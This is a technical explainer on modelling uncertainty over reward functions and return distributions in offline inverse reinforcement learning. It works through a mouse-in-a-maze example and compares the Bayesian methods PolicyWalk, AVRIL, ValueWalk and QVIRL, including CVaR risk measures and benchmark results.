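# Modelling uncertainty over reward functions and return distributions in offline inverse reinforcement learning

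## What is inferred from recorded behaviour, and what can be uncertain about it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and searches for behaviour that collects a high score. IRL starts from recordings of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for them. This is useful because for many tasks nobody can write the reward function down. For example, people can easily recognise good driving but find it hard to score, and a neuroscientist watching a mouse has no list of the mouse's goals. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, though Kalman had studied essentially the same one in 1964 as "inverse optimal control" (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,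 2026). Engineers have since applied IRL to robots, self-driving cars and navigation in Google Maps.

A reward function can be used to rank actions even in situations that the recordings never reached, where a method that copies recorded actions has nothing to copy. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) give this as the main reason for estimating a reward. A mistaken reward also does the most damage in these situations, so it matters how certain the estimate is.

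### A mouse and two ports

Suppose a mouse stands at a junction in a maze. A port two moves to the left delivers a drink worth 1 unit of reward, and a port three moves to the right delivers a drink worth 1.5. Doors close behind the mouse as it moves, so it can choose only at the junction. The run ends when it reaches either port.

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the cells of the maze), a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one trajectory:

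$$Z = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a left turn leads to a reward of 1 on the second move, for a return of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. A right turn leads to a reward of 1.5 on the third move, for a return of $0.81 \times 1.5 = 1.215$, which is higher despite the longer walk.

The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

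$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

No decisions remain after the turn at the junction, so the two optimal Q-values are the two returns, 0.9 and 1.215.

A perfect optimiser would turn right every time. Real animals and people do not, and most of the literature allows for this with a Boltzmann-rational expert, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely:

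$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}} .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ describes how reliably the expert picks the best action. At $\beta = 5$ the mouse turns right in 83% of runs, and at $\beta = 1$ in 58%.

### The inverse problem, and what "offline" takes away

If the two payoffs are hidden, the learner (the policy being trained and the algorithm that trains it) has only the maze and a log of turns. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) formulates the problem this way. The learner is given an MDP without its reward function and a set of state-action pairs from a demonstrator, and must recover the demonstrator's reward. These pairs, called demonstrations, record what the demonstrator did and in which state, but contain no rewards. Often the learner isn't given the transition function either.

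Many IRL algorithms make up for missing information by experimenting. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, run the policy in the environment, and compare the states it visits with those the expert visited. An offline IRL algorithm cannot run the policy, because it has only a fixed dataset and no further access to the environment or the expert. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) justifies this restriction on the grounds that interaction in real settings is often costly, risky or infeasible. The algorithm also cannot request another demonstration where it is most uncertain.

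If a mouse in a maze never turned left while it was being recorded, the log contains no information about how the left arm works, and no choice of reward can supply it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) therefore sets up the offline problem with two fixed datasets. One holds the expert's trajectories. The other comes from a different, possibly more exploratory policy in the same environment and is used to estimate the transition function. How much the second dataset helps depends on coverage, the extent to which the recorded data include the states and actions that a policy would reach.

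### Why one estimated reward is not enough

Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting a point estimate, and the maze shows both. Suppose that $\beta = 5$ is known. Under the Boltzmann model only the gap between the two Q-values affects the mouse's turns, so every pair of payoffs with

$$0.81\, r_{\text{right}} - 0.9\, r_{\text{left}} = 0.315$$

predicts exactly the same behaviour. The true pair (1 on the left, 1.5 on the right) satisfies this. So does a pair in which the left port is worth nothing and the right port 0.39, and so does one with 2 on the left and 2.61 on the right. There are infinitely many, and an endless log of turns would not separate them.

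The other reason is that logs are short. If a record has ten runs, eight of them to the right, the best-fitting gap is about 0.28. A mouse with that gap would turn right exactly eight times in ten runs about 30% of the time. A mouse with twice that gap would do so about 10% of the time, and a mouse indifferent between the ports about 4% of the time, so all three remain plausible. With a hundred runs and eighty right turns, indifference could be ruled out.

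More runs give a more precise estimate of the gap between the payoffs, but they cannot determine the size of each payoff. A single estimated reward does not show either uncertainty, and a policy trained on it depends on whichever values the algorithm happened to pick. If someone opens the doors or moves the ports, the best behaviour under the payoffs (0, 0.39) may differ from the best behaviour under (2, 2.61).

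The Bayesian response is to keep all the candidates and weight them. Start with a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions, multiply by the probability of the demonstrations $D$ under each, and the result is the reward posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

It is a probability distribution over which reward function is the right one.

### Three different things called reward uncertainty

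The reward posterior describes doubt about a fixed fact. The right-hand port has some definite payoff, and the analyst does not know it.

A port might also give rewards irregularly, such as a drink worth 3 on half of the visits and nothing on the others. The quantity to infer is then a reward law, the probability distribution from which each visit's reward is drawn, rather than a single value. In *ReVar* (2022), which uses a typical definition, every state and action has its own reward distribution with a mean and a variance, and the agent observes a new draw each time it takes the action. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) argue in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such laws are common in real settings. A robot gripping something soft or fragile gets different results from the same movement, and the dopamine signals that seem to act as a teaching signal in mice vary considerably from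 trial to trial.

The return can vary even when every payoff is fixed and known, because both the transitions and the policy's actions can be random. For example, a door may jam, and a mouse may not always make the same choice.

For a single, fully known MDP, the variances from the last two sources add. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the law of total variance to split the variance of the undiscounted return, under a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, into the variance of the present reward, the variance of the next state's value across possible transitions, and the average variance of the return from the next state onward. For example, a mouse always turns right towards a port, but a door jams in one run out of five and ends the run with no reward. If the mouse reaches the port, it receives a payoff with mean 1.5 and standard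 deviation 1. The door contributes $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.5^2 = 0.36$ to the variance, and the payoff contributes $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ because the mouse reaches the port in four runs out of five. The total variance is 1.16.

Adding the parts together can mislead. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which a process moves at random between two states. A steady policy earns 2 per step in one state and 10 in the other. A noisy policy earns 4 and 8, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two states are equally likely at each step, independently of earlier steps, both policies average 6 per step, and the variance per step is 16 for the steady policy and $4 + \sigma^2$ for the noisy one. At $\sigma = 3$ the noisy policy looks safer because its variance is only 13, but its reward has no lower bound, while the steady policy always earns at least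 2 per step.

The variance formula has no term for uncertainty about which MDP is correct. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, calls this parametric uncertainty and defines it as the variation in a fixed policy's average return across MDPs drawn from the posterior. It distinguishes this from internal uncertainty, which is the variation in returns when the policy is run many times in a single MDP. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses the more common terms, epistemic (from ignorance) for parametric uncertainty and aleatoric (from chance) for internal uncertainty, and reserves "return distribution" for the aleatoric kind. The reward posterior is epistemic, while the reward law and the randomness in transitions and actions are aleatoric.

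### Ten visits: a variance of 10 or of 100

All this might look like bookkeeping. It changes the answer by a factor of ten in a very small case.

Suppose a policy visits the same state and takes the same action ten times, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the ten rewards. If the reward is reported to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the variance of the return depends on what that standard deviation describes. The variance is 100 if it describes uncertainty about a fixed reward, because the same unknown value is added ten times, and 10 if it describes random variation drawn independently at each visit.

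If the report describes a reward law, the ten rewards are independent draws, so good and bad draws partly cancel. Their variances add, which gives the return a variance of $10 \times 1 = 10$ and a standard deviation of about 3.2.

If the report describes a posterior over one fixed reward $R$, the policy collects the same unknown value ten times, so the errors do not cancel. The return is $10R$, with variance $10^2 \times 1 = 100$ and standard deviation 10.

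A payoff can be uncertain both because its mean is unknown and because individual draws vary. Suppose the unknown mean has variance 0.25 and the draws vary independently around it with variance 0.75. The payoff from one visit then has variance 1, and the total from $n$ visits has variance $0.75n + 0.25n^2$. This lies between $n$, the variance if all the uncertainty came from independent draws, and $n^2$, the variance if it all came from the unknown mean.

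| Visits | Fresh draw at every visit | Mixture | One unknown value throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,575 | 10,000 |

A reward drawn afresh at each visit and a fixed but unknown reward are indistinguishable on a single visit, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. Over repeated visits they differ, even with discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, endless visits and a reward variance of 1, the variance of the discounted return is $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.3$ for fresh draws and $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$ for one unknown value.

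The same variance can arise without repeated visits to one state. Brown and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, so a floor tile's reward might depend on its colour. If a robot crosses ten different red tiles once each, the same unknown weight is added to its return ten times, and the variance is again 100.

Theoretical work often avoids the problem by assumption. Luis and colleagues, who study uncertainty about transitions, prove their results for MDPs in which no trajectory visits a state twice. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) extends a similar analysis to an unknown reward with a prior and a Bayesian update, but assumes that the rewards of different states are independent, which rules out the red tiles. These restrictions are reasonable because they help the recursion close, but a mouse that repeatedly returns to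 the same port violates the first, and most learned reward models violate the second.

The same confusion can arise within a single method. Wu and colleagues derive their reward distribution as a variational approximation to a posterior (the closest member of a convenient family of distributions), but they compute each return by drawing a new reward from it at every step. They therefore use it as a reward law, the distribution of a reward that is itself random. If the distribution also includes uncertainty about a fixed reward, that uncertainty will average out over a long trajectory when it should accumulate.

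### Which of these more data can reduce

More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of the world. A million runs will establish the probability that the door jams, but the door will still sometimes jam. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) notes that when an agent learns by acting, the variance of the model's parameters under the agent's belief tends towards 0 with experience, however random the world is. Luis and colleagues likewise note that the spread in a policy's estimated value vanishes as the posterior over transitions concentrates on the true transition probabilities.

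Those agents observe their rewards or already know them, but an offline IRL learner observes only demonstrated choices, so its reward posterior shrinks only in the directions that affect choices. Ten thousand runs of the maze would determine the gap between the two Q-values to within about 0.01, but not which of the infinitely many possible pairs of payoffs is the true one.

If the expert is modelled as Boltzmann-rational, demonstrations carry information only about the expected reward, as Bajgar and colleagues note in a footnote. Suppose the right-hand port in one maze always gives a reward of 1.5, while in a second maze it gives 3 half the time and otherwise nothing. The expected reward is the same, so the optimal Q-value is the same, and a Boltzmann-rational mouse behaves identically in both mazes. No number of recordings from such an expert will show the spread of the reward distribution.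 An expert who dislikes gambles would avoid the irregular port, and Wu and colleagues try to use this kind of behaviour in their approach, distributional IRL.

Randomness in actions is a special case because the learner can remove part of it by adopting a deterministic policy.

### CVaR: putting a number on bad outcomes

Scoring a policy by its mean return ignores the spread of possible returns. A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number and can give bad outcomes more weight. The risk measure that recurs throughout this literature is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

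Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns: −20, −4, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Their mean is 2. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR is the average of the worst two returns, −20 and −4, which is −12. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is −20, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the mean. Another policy, with equally likely returns of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, also has a mean of 2, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 0.

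An older measure, value at risk (VaR), gives only the threshold where the bad tail begins. For the first list, VaR is 1 at the same level. If the −20 were −200, VaR would still be 1, but CVaR would fall to −102. Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR partly for this reason and partly because optimising a policy for VaR is NP-hard, and so in practice intractable for large problems.

When $\alpha$ cuts through an outcome, CVaR takes the matching share of it. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the first list contributes −20, −4 and half of the 1, which gives $-23.5/2.5 = -9.4$. A formula that Brown and colleagues use handles this automatically. With $\alpha$ as the tail fraction, it reads

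$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{c}\Big(c - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, c - X)\big]\Big),$$

and for the list above the maximum lies at $c = 1$. It matters because a computed reward posterior is usually a finite set of samples, so cuts of this kind are routine. Their own $\alpha$ is a confidence level, typically 0.9 or more. Their 0.95 is the 0.05 of Wu and colleagues.

CVaR is also ambiguous until the outcomes are specified. In the ten-visit example, with normal distributions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail average lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The CVaR of the return is about −6.5 if a known reward law produces the rewards, and about −20.6 if one unknown reward applies throughout. Brown and colleagues instead take the tail over reward functions and score each by the policy's expected return. With a known law, that expected return is certain to be 0, so their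 CVaR is 0.

### The choices in order

Someone with a folder of recordings and no access to the expert has to settle several matters, and each limits the next.

1. What kind of thing is the reward? For a rule of the road, a fixed unknown function is a fair assumption. For a port that sometimes runs dry, a law is more natural. Having both is possible and costs more to estimate.
2. How does the expert choose? A Boltzmann-rational expert who cares only about expected return leaves no trace of a law's spread. A risk-averse expert can leave one, but then the analyst has to assume something about how averse.
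3. Which prior, and which approximation to the posterior? The usual candidates are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples, and variational inference.
4. Where do the transitions come from? The expert's own data may cover very little, and a second dataset is not always to be had.
5. What should the policy maximise? *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that Bayesian IRL has often computed a whole posterior and then optimised for its mean or its single most probable reward. Other work guards against the worst reward that fits. CVaR lies between, and the right setting depends on the stakes: Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.
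6. How will anyone know that the policy is good? There are no recorded rewards to add up and no trial runs, so the evidence has to come from the same folder.

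## Computing a probability distribution over reward functions

A reward posterior weights each candidate reward by how well it predicts the recorded choices. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the probability of the demonstrations has one factor for each recorded action:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}} .$$

The subscript shows which reward the optimal Q-values are for. Multiplying the probabilities treats the choices as independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this by assuming that the expert is pursuing the reward rather than exploring and that its policy doesn't change over time. An expert still learning the task during the recording would violate both assumptions.

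Suppose an expert faces the same choice between two actions four times and takes the first action three times. There are only two candidate rewards. One puts the Q-value of the first action 1 above that of the second, and the other puts it 1 below. Both have a prior probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. Under the first candidate the expert takes the first action with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.731$, so the record has probability $0.731^3 \times 0.269 = 0.105$. Under the second candidate it has probability $0.269^3 \times 0.731 = 0.014$. The posterior probability of the first candidate is

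$$\frac{0.105}{0.105 + 0.014} \approx 0.88 .$$

Each choice of the first action multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by $e^\beta$, and each choice of the second divides them by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, three choices of the first action and one of the second give odds of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, or a posterior of 0.88. The same choices give a posterior of 0.98 with $\beta = 2$ and 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$ and a prior of 0.2 on the first candidate, the posterior is 0.65.

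The posterior can give positive probability only to rewards that have positive probability under the prior. If the expert took the first action 55 times in 100, the odds in favour of the first candidate would be $e^{10}$ and its posterior probability would be above 0.9999. A gap of 0.2 would fit those choices far better than a gap of 1, but its prior probability was zero.

### Why each candidate is expensive, and how PolicyWalk copes

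The example supplied the Q-values, but in practice a sampler has to compute the optimal Q-values for each candidate reward function it tries. This requires solving a planning problem, which means finding the best behaviour in every state of the environment. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when planning requires a deep neural network, one solution can take hours, and the sampler needs thousands of solutions. At one hour each, 5,000 candidates would take about seven months.

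Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is an MCMC method that takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It saves computation at each step by reusing the optimal policy it found for the previous reward function. It assumes a finite set of states, one reward per state and known transition probabilities.

1. Pick a random point on a grid of reward vectors and find its optimal policy by policy iteration, a standard planning method that improves a policy until no change helps.
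2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. For a fixed policy these are a linear function of the rewards, so this is cheap.
4. If some action now beats the one the policy takes, run policy iteration again, starting from the current policy. A small change in the rewards usually needs only a few improvement steps.
5. Accept the proposal with probability $\min(1, \text{new posterior density} / \text{old posterior density})$. Otherwise stay at the old point. Return to step 2.

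The acceptance rule uses only a ratio, so it doesn't require the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. In the four-choice example, a chain that always proposes the other candidate always moves from the second candidate to the first, and moves from the first to the second with probability $e^{-2} = 0.135$. In the long run it spends $1/(1 + 0.135)$, or 88%, of its time at the first candidate.

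The likelihood in the 2007 paper differs from the one above because Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Adding 10 to every Q-value leaves a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices unchanged, but with $\beta = 1$ it multiplies the likelihood by $e^{10}$ for each recorded action. Only the prior's limits on rewards keep the likelihood from growing without bound. Later work, such as *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), divides by the sum over actions.

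Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the walk converges quickly. With $N$ states, a uniform prior, and payoffs bounded by a number proportional to $1/N$, it comes within an error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps that grows as $N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$. They argue that the bound on payoffs is no real restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change the likelihood. At a fixed $\beta$, an expert whose payoffs are a hundred times smaller chooses almost at random. Raising $\beta$ to compensate increases an exponential term that the bound on payoffs had kept small, so the guarantee is weakest for large problems with reliable experts.

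### AVRIL: fitting a distribution instead of sampling one

Chan and van der Schaar wanted a method for hospital records, where nobody can try out a treatment policy on patients and the transition probabilities are unknown. Their method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), uses variational inference. As Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, explain, the closest member $q$ of the chosen family is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 only if they coincide. One can minimise it without knowing the posterior by maximising the evidence lower bound:

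$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid R)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

The first term is higher for rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises differences between $q$ and the prior. In AVRIL, $q$ is a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ come from a neural network, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1.

The first term still contains the optimal Q-values of every reward that $q$ might produce. To improve $q$ by gradient steps, one would have to solve the planning problem for sampled rewards and then differentiate through the solution, which Chan and van der Schaar consider impractical. They instead train a single Q-function $Q_\theta$ alongside $q$. By the Bellman equation, a Q-function implies a reward for each recorded transition: the value now minus the discounted value at the next step. AVRIL adds a term that is large when $q$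 considers this implied reward likely. Over recorded transitions $(s,a,s',a')$ it maximises the sum of

$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \text{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,P(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the link. Without the second and third terms, the method would be behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions. Training has no inner planning loop and takes minutes.

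On MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care records, AVRIL had to predict from a patient's condition whether doctors would use a ventilator and, in a harder version, also whether they would give antibiotics. It predicted held-out decisions more accurately than the other offline methods in the comparison. This is evidence for its policy but not for its uncertainty about the reward, which can't be checked because the records contain no true reward. In a small gridworld with a known reward, the standard deviation of the inferred reward was at least high where it should be, in states the expert rarely visited.

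### Why AVRIL's posterior is too narrow

Chan and van der Schaar call their shortcut "theoretically suspect", because one Q-function cannot reflect a whole distribution over rewards. In the maze example, the mouse's turns determine only the difference between two Q-values, but AVRIL uses one pair with that difference and ties the reward distribution to it. The reward distribution should also reflect uncertainty about the level of the Q-values, but all of that uncertainty is lost.

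The width that remains depends largely on $\lambda$. Suppose a transition's implied reward is 0. The second and third terms of the objective are then largest at $\mu = 0$ and

$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda ,$$

as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. At 1 or above, the variance collapses to 0. The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula. Recording the same transition a hundred times multiplies both terms by 100 and leaves the best variance where it was.

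Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity when they compared AVRIL with their newer method, QVIRL, in a gridworld with nine states. At $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL's result was essentially the prior. At 0.2, its standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where the correct value was between 40 and 64, and at 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. This pattern matches the formula, although the collapse came at a lower $\lambda$ than the formula suggests, perhaps because an implementation can count the terms differently. The AVRIL paper gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$, and an offline problem provides no true reward to tune it against.

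### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values and subtracting

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going back requires only the Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with ValueWalk, an MCMC method that proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them. Suppose that in the maze it proposes a Q-value of 0.9 for turning left at the junction and 1.2 for the next move, into the left port. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the turn must then be $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1.2 = -0.18$, and the reward for entering the port is 1.2. ValueWalk scores these two rewards under the prior and uses the Q-values to score the recorded turns under the Boltzmann model. It then accepts or rejects the proposal based on the product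 of the scores.

Because the prior describes rewards while the walk moves through Q-values, the density needs a correction. In matrix form the subtraction is $R = (I - \gamma \bar P)Q$, where $\bar P$ contains the probability of going from each state-action pair to each other one under the policy that is best for $Q$. The prior density of $Q$ is then

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma \bar P)Q\big)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P).$$

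An example with one action and a single state that always leads back to itself shows why the determinant is needed. If $\gamma = 0.9$, then $R = 0.1\,Q$, so a prior on the reward with standard deviation 1 is a prior on the Q-value with standard deviation 10. Multiplying the reward density by the determinant, 0.1, keeps the total probability at 1. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made little difference in their experiments.

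Without a planning loop, the gradient of the posterior density is easy to compute, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient to propose points that are far away but still plausible. A random walk has to take small steps to avoid rejection, so its successive samples are nearly identical. The comparison with PolicyWalk is therefore in seconds per effective sample, the time needed to obtain as much information as one independent draw would give.

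| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as the original. Better proposals speed it up by a factor of about 13, and the move to Q-values by a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the rewards the two methods sampled.

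The nine-state grid had a goal worth 10 and an obstacle worth −30, and the prior for every state had mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After 50 recorded steps, the posterior for the goal's reward still included mildly negative values. The run ends at the goal, so an expert might head there for the reward or to escape from worse states. This ambiguity appeared as a correlation in the samples, where the goal's reward was negative only if other states' rewards were negative too. On the same data, AVRIL gave ranges about four times narrower for some states, and the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under its posterior. Its estimate of the obstacle's reward also stayed at the prior, because the expert never went there and AVRIL had no model of the transitions. Bajgar and colleagues note that ValueWalk would fail in the same way without such a model.

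For continuous states, the method samples the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. On three standard control tasks, it reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### QVIRL: a normal distribution over optimal Q-values

QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL) fits a distribution over optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. It combines ValueWalk's approach of computing rewards from Q-values with AVRIL's speed.

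For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, and an embedding, a short vector that is close to those of similar pairs. The closer two embeddings are, the more strongly their Q-values correlate. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over any set of Q-values. The correlations are essential because demonstrations provide information about the differences between Q-values, not their absolute levels. Suppose two Q-values each have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.995. Their difference has variance $2 \times 100 \times 0.005 = 1$, so the distribution can be wide for each value but fairly narrow for the difference.

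To get rewards, QVIRL applies the inverse Bellman equation to the whole distribution. The obstacle is the maximum over next actions, because the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. Bajgar and colleagues use a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two normal variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of their difference and $\nu = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)/\omega$. The exact mean of the larger one is

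$$\mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\phi(\nu),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the maximum with a normal variable that has this mean and variance, compares it with the next action, and continues until it has covered them all.

For two actions whose values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A cruder shortcut, which the paper calls max-mean, uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. Here it gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which undervalues the next state and so overstates the present reward by about 0.51 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If the means are 3 and 0, the two approximations nearly agree, at 3.01 and 3, so max-mean is inaccurate mainly when the best next action is uncertain.

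Once the maximum is normal, the reward is a sum of normal variables and is normal too. If one successor is certain and $V^*(s')$ denotes its approximated maximum, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}\big(Q^*(s,a), V^*(s')\big) + \gamma^2 \sigma_V^2 .$$

With both standard deviations at 10, a correlation of 0.99 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the variance is $100 - 178.2 + 81 = 2.8$, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7. Without the correlation term, the standard deviation would be 13.5.

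The likelihood also needs an approximation, since the Boltzmann formula now has to be averaged over uncertain Q-values. For two actions whose gap has mean $\Delta$ and variance $s^2$, QVIRL uses

$$P(a_1) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\beta \Delta}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2 s^2/\pi^2}}\right)} .$$

Uncertainty about the gap pulls the prediction towards one half. With $\beta = 1$, a gap known to be 1 gives a prediction of 0.73, while a gap with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gives 0.66. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with averages over 10,000 random draws and found it reasonably accurate, though less accurate at low correlations.

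Training minimises the loss

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log P(a \mid s) + \text{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big),$$

which resembles the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed. It differs in a way that matters for long records. The lower bound averages the log-probability of each action over $q$, whereas this loss takes the logarithm of an average, computed separately for each recorded action. If the expert faces the same choice many times, the same unknown gap applies every time, and this loss does not take that into account. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of exactly 1 predicts that the expert takes the better action 73% of the time. So does a distribution over gaps with mean 1.49 and standard deviation 2. A million recorded choices at that frequency would fit both equally well, and under a wide prior the KL term favours the wider one. The exact posterior would narrow around 1.

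### A test with known rewards

To see how close the approximations come, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and made some states terminal. In each world, a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 2$ gave five demonstrations of length five. They used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 reference samples from the posterior. For each method, they computed a 90% interval for every state's reward and counted how often it contained the true value.

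| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Average log density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Distance of reward distribution from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance of predicted policy from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

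QVIRL's intervals were right about as often as they should be, while AVRIL's were right only about half the time, even though the testers had chosen the $\lambda$ that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on ten separate gridworlds. Yet AVRIL's predictions of the expert's actions were not much further from the reference than QVIRL's, so a method can predict actions tolerably well even when its uncertainty estimates for the reward are badly wrong.

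The test was also favourable to QVIRL because both the prior and $\beta$ matched the process that generated the data, which an analyst with real recordings can't arrange. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about most of them. Reporting the prior and ignoring the demonstrations would also have given 90% coverage, with an average log density of about −2.52. QVIRL's −2.44 and ValueWalk's −2.43 are only slightly better, and AVRIL's −7.57 is much worse. QVIRL's result thus shows that its intervals are not overconfident when data are scarce, but the test provides little evidence about whether they narrow correctly when data are plentiful.

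QVIRL runs took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except on Atari games. Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL's posterior to produce risk-averse policies and to choose which demonstration to request next.

### Prior, beta and auxiliary states

When choices leave a reward undetermined, its estimate depends on the prior. Suppose an endless log has fixed the mouse's gap at exactly $0.81\,r_{\text{right}} - 0.9\,r_{\text{left}} = 0.315$, and the prior for each payoff is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is 0.17 for the right port and −0.19 for the left. The 90% intervals are −1.05 to 1.40 for the right port and −1.29 to 0.91 for the left, so both exclude the true payoffs of 1.5 and 1. With a prior mean of 1 for each port, the posterior means would be 1.22 and 0.75. More recordings of the same choice would not correct the estimates under either prior.

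Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the task. A uniform prior is suitable when the analyst has no information about the rewards. A normal or Laplace prior with its peak at 0 suits tasks in which most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of its range suits tasks with a few valuable goals. If neighbouring states are likely to have related rewards, an Ising prior can link them.

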